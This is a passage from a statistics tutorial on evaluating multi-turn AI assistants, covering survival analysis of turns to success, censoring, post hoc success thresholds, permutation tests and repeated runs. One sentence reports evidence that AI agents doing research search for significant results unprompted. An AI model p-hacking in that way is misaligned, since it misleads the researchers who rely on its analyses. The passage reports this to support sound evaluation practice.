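B: 1 + 1 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 5.0

Each value is the share of conversations that start the next turn without having succeeded, so adding the values over eight turns gives the average number of turns that a conversation starts without having succeeded. Setting failures to eight gave the same figures, so the recommenders' AT is a restricted mean whenever every failure runs to the cap. It is "restricted" because it covers only the first eight turns, so it doesn't require guessing how long A would need on scenario 5 without a cap.

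The hazard shows when an assistant is making progress, but it is easy to misread. Pitman de Castro's team also ran 998 simulated customers through up to six turns each, and recorded whether the assistant had displayed the product each customer was after. It had done so for 28% by turn 1, 45% by turn 2, 53% by turn 3, 57% by turn 4, 60% by turn 5 and 63% by turn 6. The hazards are roughly 28%, 23%, 16%, 9%, 7% and 6%. This might look like an assistant that gets worse as it goes on. But the easy requests succeed and leave the count first, so later turns contain more and more hard ones, and the hazard would fall even if the assistant handled each request equally well at every turn. (The six published percentages also give a restricted mean of about 3.6 turns, which the paper doesn't report.)

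In a study with ten conversations, single hazards mean very little. B's 40% at turn 6 is two conversations out of five.

### When a conversation stops early

Suppose a server fault cuts off B's conversation on scenario 9 after turn 4. It counts among the conversations still trying at turns 1 to 4, then leaves the count without a success. From turn 5 there are five conversations left instead of six, and the calculation becomes:

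| Turn | B: successes among those still trying | Hazard | Share not yet successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 of 10 | 0.20 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0 of 6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 7 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0 of 1 | 0 | 0.12 |

Estimated success by turn 8 rises from 80% to 88%, and restricted mean turns fall from 5.0 to 4.84. In effect, the method divides the lost conversation's weight equally among the five that continue, so each counts for 0.12 of the total instead of 0.10. Four of those five succeed, so this amounts to assuming that the lost one probably would have too.

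The assumption is wrong in this case because scenario 9 never succeeds in the full data, but this error is due to chance. If the fault occurs at random, it will interrupt would-be successes and failures roughly in proportion to their numbers, and the errors tend to cancel over many studies. The method requires non-informative censoring, which means that among conversations that have gone the same number of turns without success, those that stop have the same prospects as those that continue.

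The assumption fails if a frustrated user gives up after turn 4. People quit when a conversation is going badly, so those who leave are less likely to have succeeded than those who stay. If the user in scenario 9 quits, the conversation should still count as unsuccessful through turn 8, which brings B back to 80% and 5.0 turns. Counting it as a four-turn conversation would lower the average to 4.6 turns, improving B's result because a user gave up.

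Quitting is a competing event, meaning one that happens before the event of interest and rules it out. The clearest way to report it is to split the conversations by outcome at each turn. By turn 8, B would have succeeded in 80% of conversations, lost the user in 10% and not yet succeeded in the other 10%. The 88% figure would instead estimate how many conversations might have succeeded by then if nobody ever quit and quitters were no less likely to succeed than anyone else.

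In some tests, the simulated user can quit. *One Battle After Another* (Jia, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested how long models can follow a growing and changing list of instructions, with a simulated user who quits after three failed turns in a row. Over 150 dialogues, GPT-5 lasted 19.32 turns on average and Mistral Large 3 lasted 7.86. A longer conversation is a better result in this test, because the length depends directly on performance. If a tester treated those endings as neutral cut-offs, they would be assuming that a model that had just failed three turns in a row would have done as well from then on as models whose conversations were still going.

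Many real interruptions fall between a random fault and a user quitting in frustration. A time limit on the whole test and a limit on how much text the model can take in both tend to cut off slow conversations. If a product's users would also run into the text limit, reaching it is a failure of the product.

Conversations stopped by a safety filter are also hard to count. In *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a simulated user pushed companion chatbots toward harmful behavior such as manipulation or encouraging self-harm. The safety filter of the model playing the user stopped some dialogues partway. The paper excludes those dialogues from its unsafe rates and reports how many were completed. A filter seems most likely to stop a conversation that is turning harmful, so the reported rates may be somewhat too low. Censoring the dialogues at the point where they stopped would use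 more of the data but wouldn't remove this bias.

When the cause of an interruption is unclear, a tester can calculate the result under the worst and best assumptions. If the lost conversation on scenario 9 would never have succeeded, B has 80% success and 5.0 restricted mean turns. If it would have succeeded at the next turn, B has 90% and 4.7. The range is narrow because only one conversation is missing. If three of ten were missing, the range could easily be wider than the difference between the assistants.

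The invented study's protocol would instead remove the scenario for both assistants if a server fault recurred on the rerun. Without scenario 9, A succeeds in four of nine scenarios and B in eight of nine, with restricted means of 5.6 and 4.7. Removing the scenario keeps the comparison fair but discards A's complete conversation and the first four turns of B's. This is reasonable for cheap simulated conversations. With human users, censoring makes better use of the data already collected, because people can't repeat a conversation as if for the first time.

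### Studies of time until failure

Most recent work that applies survival analysis to language models measures time until something goes wrong. The arithmetic is the same as for turns to success, but a higher survival curve is better when the event is a failure.

The largest example is *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), by Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung. It adapts the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and receive two. At each of 20 steps, a model chooses between "I wait" and "I eat the marshmallow", and eating ends the run. The researchers tested eight models, most of them now superseded, under 64 conditions each, with 84,540 runs in total. They varied the character the model was asked to play, whether it could see what others chose, and whether it had to question itself before deciding.

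Models ate early in 14,025 runs (16.6%). The paper gives 17.6%, apparently because it averages over conditions instead of runs. About 6% ate at the first step. The curves also show differences between models that a single final rate would hide. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed mostly at the start, while Llama 3.1 8B's failures clustered both early and late. A team using Flash-Lite would want to fix its opening behavior, and a team using Llama would also have to worry about long sessions.

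To separate the influences, Bogdanov and colleagues fitted a regression for the hazard:

log[h / (1 − h)] = (a term for the step) + (a term for each condition)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of eating at a step, given that the model hasn't eaten yet. The step term lets the risk rise and fall over time, and the condition terms shift the log-odds by the same amount at every step. When a model played a child, its odds of eating at any step were 8.65 times those of a model playing an adult. Compulsory self-questioning raised the odds by a factor of 1.10. Seeing others' choices made no detectable difference.

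Two of the paper's summary figures seem to contain mistakes that are easy to make in a small study. The paper reports a median of about 17 steps, but more than four-fifths of runs never ended early, so the overall curve never comes near 0.5 and the median is "not reached", as for assistant A. The paper also reports a restricted mean of 16.47 steps. If that covered all 20 steps, the runs that waited to the end would alone contribute at least 16.49. The area therefore seems to cover 19 steps, probably because the researchers numbered them from 0 to 19. Multiplying the share of runs that never have the event by the length of the study gives a minimum for the restricted mean, and checking against it catches many errors.

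Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) studied how long models stick to a right answer under pressure in *Time-to-Inconsistency*. They asked nine models 700 academic questions and followed each question with up to eight messages meant to change the model's mind, such as an appeal to expert opinion or a rude dismissal. They treated the first wrong answer as the event and censored conversations that had none by turn 8. The data contained 36,951 turns.

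The study kept only conversations in which the model's first answer was right, since a model can't abandon a right answer it never gave. This makes sense for the study's question, but it brings back the selection problem from A and B. Each model is measured on a different set of questions, and a weak model's set is mainly easy ones. Its curve may look better than it would on the questions that a stronger model also got right. To compare two models, it would be safer to use only questions that both answered correctly at first, and to report how many that leaves.

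Their main finding was that an abrupt change of subject or wording between consecutive user messages sharply raised the hazard of a wrong answer. Greater total change since the start of the conversation was associated with a lower hazard. They suggest that models adapt in conversations that survive several shifts. Selection could also explain some of this, because a conversation that has already survived a lot of change is more likely to concern a question that is easy for the model.

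Both studies fit their regressions to tens of thousands of observations. With ten or even fifty conversations, a tester can draw the curve and calculate the restricted mean but shouldn't estimate the effects of several conditions at once.

The curve also has to come from following the same conversations over time, so it can't be built by joining rates from separate runs of different lengths. Liao's team generated 1,300 dialogues per model at each of four lengths, one, three, five and seven turns, as separate runs. The average unsafe rate rose from 9.8% at one turn to 28.1% at seven. But only 16.4% of the unsafe seven-turn dialogues became unsafe at turn 1. That is between 4% and 5% of all seven-turn dialogues, about half the rate in the one-turn runs. The first turn of a long test was therefore not equivalent to a one-turn test. The simulated user may apply pressure more gradually when it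 has more turns.

### What to report

A small study should report the success-by-turn curve, restricted mean turns and the number of failures together. For the invented study, the text could read: "With a cap of eight turns, A failed in 6 of 10 conversations and B in 2 of 10. Restricted mean turns were 5.8 for A and 5.0 for B. The two had the same success rate up to turn 4, and B's was higher from turn 5." A table of success rates at each turn can replace a plot. Each reported number also needs an interval, which will be wide with ten conversations.

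None of the three is enough on its own. An assistant that succeeded in all ten scenarios at turn 5 would have the same restricted mean as B, 5.0, but no failures. Some users would prefer that assistant, while others would accept the risk of failure to get B's quick answers in scenarios 1 to 4. This difference is visible in the curve but not in the restricted mean. The report can also include the average over successes, as long as it labels that average and gives the number of successes behind it.

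If any conversations stopped early, the report should list how many, at which turn and why, and state how the calculation treated each kind.

Fewer turns are not always better, as Sun and Zhang's one-question recommender showed. In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave models ambiguous requests and let them ask up to five clarifying questions before answering. K2-V2 asked almost none (0.0019 per conversation) and identified what the user meant 39% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 1.38 and succeeded 84% of the time. K2-Think V2 asked 4.08 and succeeded 74% of the time, so asking more questions didn't guarantee a better result.

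K2-V2 has by far the lowest turn count because a wrong answer ends the conversation. Counting each failure as five turns corrects for this. K2-V2's failures alone would then bring its average to at least 3.0, while Gemini's average couldn't exceed 2.2. Any test in which the assistant decides when to stop needs this correction, because otherwise an assistant that answers too early will appear efficient.

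The correction works only if the success rule counts a premature answer as a failure. Ta and colleagues note that extra confirmation may be preferable to a short conversation when the stakes are high. Suppose an assistant books a non-refundable flight at turn 2 without checking the date, and the date happens to be right. Under a rule based only on the booking, this is a fast success, and an assistant that checks first and books at turn 3 looks slower. If the testers think the check is part of doing the job properly, they should write it into the success rule so that the extra turn doesn't count against the assistant that checks.

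## When the success threshold was chosen after the scores were seen

The success counts and turns to success for A and B depend on a threshold of 7, which the protocol fixed before the first conversation. If the testers had instead chosen 7 after seeing all the scores, the counts would be the same, but they would be much weaker evidence that B is better.

### Moving the threshold

The final scores show how much the choice matters:

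| Final score needed for success | A | B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | A by 1 |
| 7 or more | 4 of 10 | 7 of 10 | B by 3 |
| 8 or more | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 | A by 1 |
| 9 or more | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | A by 2 |

B leads at only one of these four thresholds. (It also leads by 10 to 9 at a threshold of 4, but few people would call a 4 a success.) At a threshold of 7, B succeeded in 70% of conversations and A in 40%. Both figures are correct, but they are misleading without the other rows.

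In eight scenarios the final scores differ by one point, so only a threshold equal to the higher score counts one assistant as successful and the other as not. A won four of these scenarios, by 9 to 8 (twice), 8 to 7 and 6 to 5. B won the other four, three of them by 7 to 6. A threshold of 7 therefore counts three of B's wins and none of A's.

Each assistant's successes at every threshold from 1 to 10 add up to 66, the same as the sum of its final scores. The two totals always match when scores are whole numbers, because a conversation that scores 6 passes six of the ten thresholds. A and B have the same mean score, so B's lead at one threshold has to be balanced by A's leads at others.

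Published rankings change for the same reason. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked ten models for invented references by scoring how well each citation matched a real publication. When the researchers lowered the score needed for a match from 80 to 65, eight models moved by at most one place in the ranking. The other two, kimi-k2.5 and mistral-small-3, moved a lot, probably because kimi-k2.5 had unusually many citations scoring between 65 and 79 and mistral-small-3 had few.

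Results based on few runs can be more sensitive to the threshold. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) ran each of eight models five times per topic to see which arguments it consistently included. Its main analysis counted an argument as "core" if it appeared in at least three of the five runs. Requiring two runs gave nearly the same ranking of models by their share of core arguments, with a rank correlation of 0.92, where 1 means identical rankings. Requiring four gave a correlation of 0.40. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest core share under the loosest rule and tied for fifth under the strictest.

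Rankings tend to change less with the threshold in larger benchmarks that compare systems whose scores are far apart. *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which tests how well models use software tools, gives pass rates for 20 models at three thresholds and calls the choice "a reporting decision rather than a scoring decision". Its rankings at 0.50 and 0.75 had a correlation of 0.965. This gives little reason to expect similar stability when comparing two similar assistants on ten scenarios.

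Turns to success also depends on the threshold, since a conversation can't reach 7 before it reaches 6. With a threshold of 7, restricted mean turns are 5.8 for A and 5.0 for B. Suppose A and B each reached 6 one turn before they reached 7, and A also reached 6 at turn 4 in scenarios 5 to 8. With a threshold of 6, restricted mean turns would then be 3.8 for A and 4.2 for B, so A would be faster than B instead of slower.

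### A sweep in a recent safety study

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-Steer*, trained models that handle images and text to stay safe when a user works up to a harmful request over several turns. A judge scored the safety of each reply from −3 to 3. A conversation failed at the first reply that scored below a threshold, normally 2, and the researchers also tried 0, 1 and 3. The estimated shares of conversations that got through ten turns without failing were:

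| A reply fails if it scores below | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 80% |
| 1 | 5% | 74% |
| 2 | 4% | 71% |
| 3 | 2% | 42% |

The trained model is far ahead at every threshold, but its lead shrinks from 71 percentage points to about 40 depending on which is chosen.

The threshold also changes what "unsafe" means. In the judge's instructions, negative scores are for replies that give risky or harmful help, a plain "No" scores 1, and a correct refusal that lectures the user scores 2. With a threshold of 3, even that correct refusal counts as a safety failure. The row for 0 is probably closest to what most readers would take "unsafe" to mean.

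Hu and colleagues also varied the average scores that a whole conversation needed to pass. For the larger of their two main models, their method's lead in safety pass rate over the strongest earlier method was 6.6 points under the loose rule, 9.7 under the default and 7.6 under the strict one. The default gave the largest lead, but the method led under all three rules.

### What a threshold costs even when it was fixed in advance

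Turning scores into successes and failures loses information, even if the testers chose the threshold honestly. With a threshold of 7, conversations that end at 7 and 9 both count as successes, while one that ends at 6 counts as a failure.

Medical researchers call this a responder analysis, because it sorts patients into those who responded to a treatment and those who didn't. Snapinn and Jiang (2007), in *Responder analyses and the assessment of a clinically relevant treatment effect*, calculated how many more patients it requires. They assumed that scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, and asked how many patients per group would give a 90% chance of detecting a true difference:

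| True difference, in standard deviations | Comparing mean scores | Threshold midway between the means | Threshold 1 standard deviation from midway | Threshold 2 standard deviations from midway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 526 | 827 | 1,204 | 4,053 |
| 0.5 | 84 | 133 | 197 | 689 |
| 1.0 | 21 | 34 | 53 | 200 |

A threshold works best midway between the two means, but even there the study needs about 60% more patients. A threshold far from the middle can require nearly eight times as many.

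A short formula comes close to these ratios when the true difference is small:

sample size with a threshold ÷ sample size with full scores ≈ p(1 − p) / φ(c)²

Here c is the threshold's distance from the midpoint in standard deviations, p is the share of scores above the threshold, and φ(c) is the height of the standard bell curve at c. The numerator is the random variation in a yes-or-no result. The denominator depends on how many scores are close enough to the threshold for a small improvement to push them over it. The ratio is 0.25 / 0.159, or about 1.57, when the threshold is at the midpoint. It rises to 2.3 at one standard deviation away and 7.6 at two.

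Ten conversations judged pass or fail therefore carry about as much information as six graded ones, even with the threshold in the best place. Altman and Royston (2006), in *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, give much the same estimate for a split at the median, which they compare to discarding a third of the data. Real judge scores are whole numbers and rarely follow a bell curve, so the exact loss will differ.

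A threshold sometimes shows a difference that the means don't. Snapinn and Jiang describe two groups with the same mean but different success rates, because their scores have different spreads. A and B are a bit like this, since A's scores run from 3 to 9 and B's from 4 to 8. But in such cases some users do better with one system and others do worse, and neither a mean nor a single success rate describes that well.

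Using a few grades keeps much of the information lost with two categories. Altman and Royston say that the loss can be quite small with four or five groups. In *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, Cole (2026) tested automated judges whose verdicts serve as rewards in training. He constructed 14 changes that moved a judge's underlying scores toward or away from the pass mark without crossing it. None showed up in pass-or-fail verdicts, but all 14 showed up with three grades. He recommends at least three grades, such as "fully", "partially" and "not met".

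### What picking the best threshold adds

Choosing a threshold because of its result also makes chance differences look real. Researchers often judge a difference by its p-value, the probability of seeing one at least that large if no true difference existed. If they call a result significant when p is below 0.05, they will get false positives in about 5% of studies where no true difference exists, provided they run one test chosen in advance.

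Cancer researchers have studied what happens when a threshold is chosen after the data are seen, because they often divide patients into "high" and "low" groups by a tumor measurement and then compare survival. A common method tries every possible cutpoint and keeps the one with the smallest p-value. Altman (1998), in *Suboptimal analysis using 'optimal' cutpoints*, puts the false-positive rate of this method at around 40% and says that a reported p-value of 0.002 corresponds to a true p-value of 0.05. In a breast cancer study he cites, the reported p-values for two markers were 0.0224 and 0.0028, but correcting for the search raised them to 0.29 and 0.06.

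In *Estimating the Effect of a Prognostic or Risk Factor*, Holländer, Sauerbrei and Schumacher took data from 109 breast cancer patients and randomly reassigned one tumor measurement among them, so that it could have no real connection with survival. They then searched for the best cutpoint. They did this 100 times and got a significant result in 44.

Searching for the best cutpoint also exaggerates effects and makes confidence intervals too narrow. In the real data, the best cutpoint gave p = 0.007 and a risk 2.37 times as high in one group as in the other, with a 95% interval from 1.27 to 4.43. After correction, p was 0.123 and the interval ran from 0.74 to 5.97, which includes 1, the value for no difference. In simulations with no true effect, the uncorrected 95% intervals contained the true value only about 60% of the time. Coverage was close to 95% when the true effect was large, so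 the problem is worst for the small differences that people most need help judging.

A tester can work out roughly how bad the problem could be for a given number of thresholds. If k tests are independent and each has a 5% false-positive rate, the probability of at least one false positive is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k

For four thresholds this is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. For 50 it would be 92%.

But thresholds on the same scores aren't independent, so the true rate is lower. When the threshold in the invented study moves from 6 to 7, only the four conversations that scored exactly 6 change from success to failure. The other sixteen count as before, so the two tests largely overlap. *Finding Optimal Cutpoints for Continuous Covariates with Binary and Time-to-Event Outcomes* (Williams, Mandrekar and colleagues, 2006) cites simulations in which testing 50 cutpoints gave false positives up to 50% of the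 time, well below the 92% expected if the tests were independent.

The medical figures don't transfer exactly to assistants. In those studies, researchers search for a cutoff on a measurement that can have dozens of distinct values, and they use that measurement to predict the outcome. An evaluator has perhaps four plausible thresholds and applies them to the outcome itself. The false-positive rate for four thresholds should therefore be between 5% and 18.5%. This is lower than 40% but could still be more than three times the stated rate.

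Choosing the threshold after seeing the scores can exaggerate a difference even if the tester never calculates a p-value. In the invented study, B has three more successful conversations than A at the threshold that favors B most, but an average of a quarter of a conversation fewer than A across the four thresholds.

Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, measured both the exaggeration and the instability with real scores. They pooled data from 44,503 people who had filled in a depression questionnaire, and found that a threshold of 8 worked best overall. Then they drew 1,000 random samples of 100 people and found the best threshold in each. It ranged from 2 to 21, and was 8 in only 17% of the samples. On average, the chosen thresholds overstated the share of depressed people that the questionnaire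 detects by 6.4 percentage points. When the researchers used 8 for every sample, the average error was below one point. In samples of 1,000 people, the best threshold varied less but still ranged from 5 to 11.

### Choices that nobody made on purpose

A tester who tries four thresholds and reports the best one knows they searched for it. The problem is harder to notice when testers run only one analysis. Suppose they look through the scores, see several of B's conversations at 7 and several of A's at 6, and decide that a good answer obviously starts at 7. They calculate one pair of success rates and never try another threshold. If the scores had clustered around 8, they might have found 8 just as obvious.

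*The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) argues that letting the data determine which comparison to make creates the same multiple-comparisons problem as a deliberate search. The false-positive rate depends on what the testers would have done with other data, which nobody records. *Questions about too good to be true* (Gelman, 2014) applies the argument to a disputed study whose researchers may not have been "mining the data". Their analysis fitted their general hypothesis, but they were still free to choose which cases to exclude and which comparisons to make.

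A reader can reasonably doubt a threshold chosen after the scores were seen, even if the testers were honest. The testers could also have used the best score instead of the final one, counted success only if it lasted, or excluded a conversation that seemed odd. Those three choices, with two options each, already allow eight possible analyses.

Tests of AI systems have an extra weakness because they are so easy to rerun. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that a researcher can query a released model repeatedly, revising the analysis each time. A dated protocol can't prove that nobody tried the experiment beforehand. The paper also cites evidence that AI systems doing research often search for significant results without being told to. A team that has an AI agent analyze its results should therefore log every analysis the agent ran, including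 the thresholds it tried and dropped.

### Repairs, from strongest to weakest

The best repair is for the testers to write down 7 as the threshold, run A and B on new scenarios, and report only the new conversations as the test of whether B is better. They should expect B's lead to shrink, since they chose 7 partly because B's lead was large at that threshold. Rerunning the same ten scenarios would be much less convincing. If A tends to finish with a score just below 7 on scenarios 5 to 7, a rerun will probably repeat the pattern without showing whether it holds for other tasks.

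*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking* proposes registering the analysis before the next model comes out, so that nobody can have tried it on that model. This is a stronger guarantee, but it suits claims about AI models in general. A team deciding between today's A and B needs new scenarios instead, because a new version of B would be a different assistant.

With a large data set, a tester can approximate a test on new data by choosing the threshold on one half and testing it on the other. Ten scenarios are too few for this. In the odd-numbered scenarios, the gap is largest at a threshold of 7, where B leads 4 to 2. In the even-numbered scenarios, B leads 3 to 2 at that threshold. If the testers had started with the even half, they would have found a gap of one conversation at every threshold from 6 to 9, and no reason to choose one of these thresholds over another.

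If new conversations are impossible, a permutation test can account for the search. It rests on the idea that if A and B were equally good, it would be a matter of chance which of them got which score on a scenario. In a study with paired scenarios it works like this:

1. Find the largest gap in successes between A and B over all the thresholds considered. Here it is 3, at a threshold of 7.
2. For each scenario, randomly swap the two scores or leave them as they are.
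3. Repeat the whole search on the swapped data and record its largest gap.
4. Do this many times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the largest gap is at least as big as the real one.

In the invented data, a gap of 3 can arise only if scenarios 5, 6 and 7 all favor the same assistant. This happens in a quarter of all possible swaps, so chance would produce a gap as large as B's lead one time in four (p = 0.25). Searching for a threshold doesn't raise the p-value here, because no other threshold could have produced a gap that large, but it would in most data sets.

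Every round must repeat the search for a threshold, because swapping scores and then testing only the threshold of 7 would leave out the search that caused the problem. Ognibene, Pezzolo and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple, Test-Based Method to Control the Overestimation Bias*, tried a permutation test on simulated samples of 20 to 200 patients. It cut the false-positive rate from about 37% to about 5%. But with 20 patients and a small true difference, it detected that difference only 11% of the time. They still regard validation on new data as the gold standard. The test also cannot correct for options that the testers forgot they had considered.

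A weaker repair is to show the result at every threshold, as in the table for A and B. This doesn't correct the false-positive rate, but it stops researchers from hiding an unfavorable threshold. In *Dichotomization*, Heavner, Phillips and colleagues (2010) compared how common high cholesterol was among heavier and lighter people, using data on 19,340 American adults. The odds of high cholesterol were between 1.1 and 1.9 times as high in the heavier group, depending on where they divided "heavy" from "not heavy". A researcher could therefore report almost no association or a strong one, and readers who saw only one figure couldn't tell how much it depended on the threshold.

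Two researchers proposed that plot in 1991 and advised anyone who needed a single cutpoint to choose the one with the largest stable effect. Critics attacked the method for encouraging people to pick thresholds by the results they gave, and researchers largely abandoned it. Heavner and colleagues want to revive the plot to show results, not to choose a threshold.

*Perception or Prejudice* (2026), a benchmark of how models judge personality, recalculated its ranking of 27 models under 27 combinations of three thresholds. The rankings stayed close to the original, with correlations of at least 0.925. The top three changed only when the judge's score had to be at least 8 out of 10, which left even the best model with a success rate of about 4.7%. The paper also promises to release the score for each item so that others can apply their own thresholds. A small study can make this possible by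 printing all its final scores, which for A and B takes one short table.

Testers can also drop the threshold and compare the scores themselves. *Avoiding causal fraud in the evaluation of clinical benefits of treatments* (Liu, Senn and Howard, 2025) favors this for trials of Alzheimer's drugs, warning that a trivially small improvement can push borderline patients over a threshold and look like a meaningful response. B's lead at 7 is similar, since it consists of three one-point differences. The mean difference between A and B is zero regardless of the threshold. But it can't replace the success rate when users need a completed booking, and switching to the mean only because the testers disliked the success rates is also a post hoc choice.

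The testers should at least label the threshold "post hoc" and explain why they chose it. In *Reporting recommendations for tumor marker prognostic studies (REMARK)*, Altman, McShane and colleagues (2012) ask researchers to describe how they determined any cutpoint, and to report analyses suggested by the data as exploratory. For the invented study, the label could read: "We chose the threshold of 7 after seeing the scores, because it seemed to separate complete answers from incomplete ones. At a threshold of 7, B had more successes than A (7 against 4), but A had more at 6, 8 and 9." Disclosing this lets readers discount the evidence, but doesn't make it any stronger.

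### When the right threshold becomes clear only from the data

Some testers will object that they can't know where success begins until they have read real conversations. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) gives good evidence for this. People who graded the outputs of language models kept changing their criteria as they worked, which the paper calls criteria drift. They needed criteria to start grading, but had to grade outputs to find out what those criteria were. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026) presents a scoring tool based on the same observation, in which users develop their criteria from examples.

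A revised criterion may fit only the outputs that prompted it. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found that experts and ordinary users refined their criteria after seeing outputs. It raises, but does not answer, the question of how much of this was real learning and how much was a reaction to the particular outputs they had seen.

When choosing a threshold, it helps to look at the scores without knowing which assistant earned them. A has no final score of 7 and B has none of 6, so anyone comparing the two columns will see a natural break between 6 and 7. The break disappears in the combined list of twenty scores, which has four 6s and four 7s. It came from a difference between the assistants, which is what the threshold is supposed to measure.

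Reading the conversations can provide a better reason for a threshold. Someone could remove the assistants' names, mix the transcripts, and ask two readers which users got everything they needed. If both readers say yes for nearly every conversation scored 7 and no for nearly every one scored 6, that supports 7 as a definition of success. But if the testers already knew that 7 favored B when they chose it, the readers' agreement doesn't remove the bias from that choice, and the comparison still needs new conversations.

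Settling the threshold on pilot conversations avoids this problem, because the results exclude them.

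## Working out how many independent conversations there are

Assistant A's ten conversations contain 80 scored turns. A never reached 7 in six of those conversations, so all 48 of their scores are below 7. If a tester reported the share of the 80 turns that scored 7 or more, with an interval calculated as if each turn were a separate test, the tester would be counting six failures as 48.

Two results are independent if knowing one doesn't help predict the other. How wide an uncertainty interval should be depends on the number of independent results, which can be much smaller than the number of rows in the data file.

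### Turns in the same conversation

A turn's score depends on the turns before it, especially in the invented study, where each score rates the state of the task so far. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, calculated 66 measures turn by turn in 202 conversations between people and AI systems. The average correlation between one turn and the next was 0.91 for cumulative measures, which carry all earlier turns forward, and close to 0 for some measures of a single turn.

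Schessl then checked which measures were associated with labels for manipulative behavior. Treating the turns as independent gave 65 significant associations, but only 30 remained after allowing for dependence between turns. The drop may be smaller in other datasets. These conversations came from four people, one of whom supplied 79% of the turns, and the two analyses mostly agreed on three public collections of dialogue.

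Biologists call this mistake pseudoreplication. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, gives an example in which a researcher takes two rats from a population whose true average is 50 and measures each rat ten times. Treating the twenty measurements as independent gives a 95% interval from 32.9 to 40.2, which misses the true value. Averaging each rat's measurements first gives an interval from −46.3 to 119.4. This second interval is too wide to be useful, but it correctly reflects how little one can learn about a population from two rats.

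The final score and turns to success avoid this problem because each conversation supplies only one value.

### Runs of the same scenario

An assistant rarely has the same conversation twice, because its replies and the simulated user's messages vary by chance. The judge's scores also vary by chance. If a tester ran each of A's ten scenarios ten times, the resulting 100 conversations would be more informative than ten conversations, but less informative than 100 conversations on 100 different scenarios.

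The reason is that scores vary from two sources. Between-scenario variance measures how much the scenarios differ in the average score A would get over endless runs. Within-scenario variance measures how much A's score changes when it repeats the same scenario. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.) With m scenarios and r runs of each,

variance of the overall mean = between/m + within/(m × r)

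Adding scenarios reduces both the between-scenario and within-scenario terms, while adding runs per scenario reduces only the within-scenario term. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies this split to language model evaluations and notes that extra runs have little effect once the within-scenario variance divided by the number of runs per scenario is much smaller than the between-scenario variance.

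A's ten final scores have a variance of 3.6, but the tester can't tell from one run per scenario how much of that comes from differences between scenarios and how much from differences between runs of the same scenario. Suppose the tester runs every scenario twice. The variance of the two scores for a scenario averages 1.2, which is the within-scenario variance. The ten scenario averages have a variance of 3.0. Averaging two runs halves the within-scenario variance to 0.6, so the between-scenario variance is 3.0 − 0.6 = 2.4.

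The square root of the variance of the mean is the standard error, which measures how far the mean typically falls from its true value:

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Conversations | Standard error of A's mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.50 |
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 0.27 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 0.19 |

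With ten scenarios, the standard error can't fall below 0.49 however many runs the tester adds. Running one conversation on each of twenty scenarios gives a lower standard error than that. These figures are rough because a variance estimated from ten scenarios could easily be half or twice the true one.

All this assumes that the tester wants to know about similar scenarios outside the test. If a company cares only about these ten, perhaps because it reruns them before every release, the between-scenario term drops out of the standard error. Repeats are then well worth running, because the standard error falls from 0.35 with one run to 0.11 with ten.

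New scenarios also take work to write. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give a formula for the number of runs that yields the most precision for a given budget:

best r = √(within/between × cost of a new scenario/cost of one run)

If a new scenario costs as much as 18 conversations, the best number of runs per scenario for A is √(0.5 × 18) = 3. If new scenarios were free, one run of each would be best. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance on a multiple-choice test to the questions, and its method likewise adds new questions before it tries new wordings of the prompt.

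### What 100 repeated conversations are worth

Statisticians describe how alike repeated runs are with the intraclass correlation, ρ (rho):

ρ = between/(between + within)

For A it is 2.4/3.6, or about 0.67. The design effect then shows how much larger the variance is than it would be with the same number of independent conversations:

design effect = 1 + (r − 1) × ρ

Ten runs of each scenario give a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.67 ≈ 7, so A's 100 conversations are equivalent to about 100/7 ≈ 14 independent ones. Even unlimited runs of the same 10 scenarios would be equivalent to only about 10/0.67 ≈ 15 independent conversations.

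The formula comes from survey research, where the clusters might be medical practices and the repeated observations might be their patients. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* explains that each patient counts fully if patients in the same practice are no more alike than patients from different practices, and that there is no point in measuring more than one patient per practice if they are identical.

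Measured values of ρ vary a lot. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and found a median ρ of 0.74. At that value, ten problems give no more information than about 13 independent ones, however many times each is run. On average, the models passed or failed about 80% of the problems in all five runs, which left little variation for repeats to average out. The models gave single replies to coding problems at a setting that kept randomness fairly low, so conversations may well vary more from run to run.

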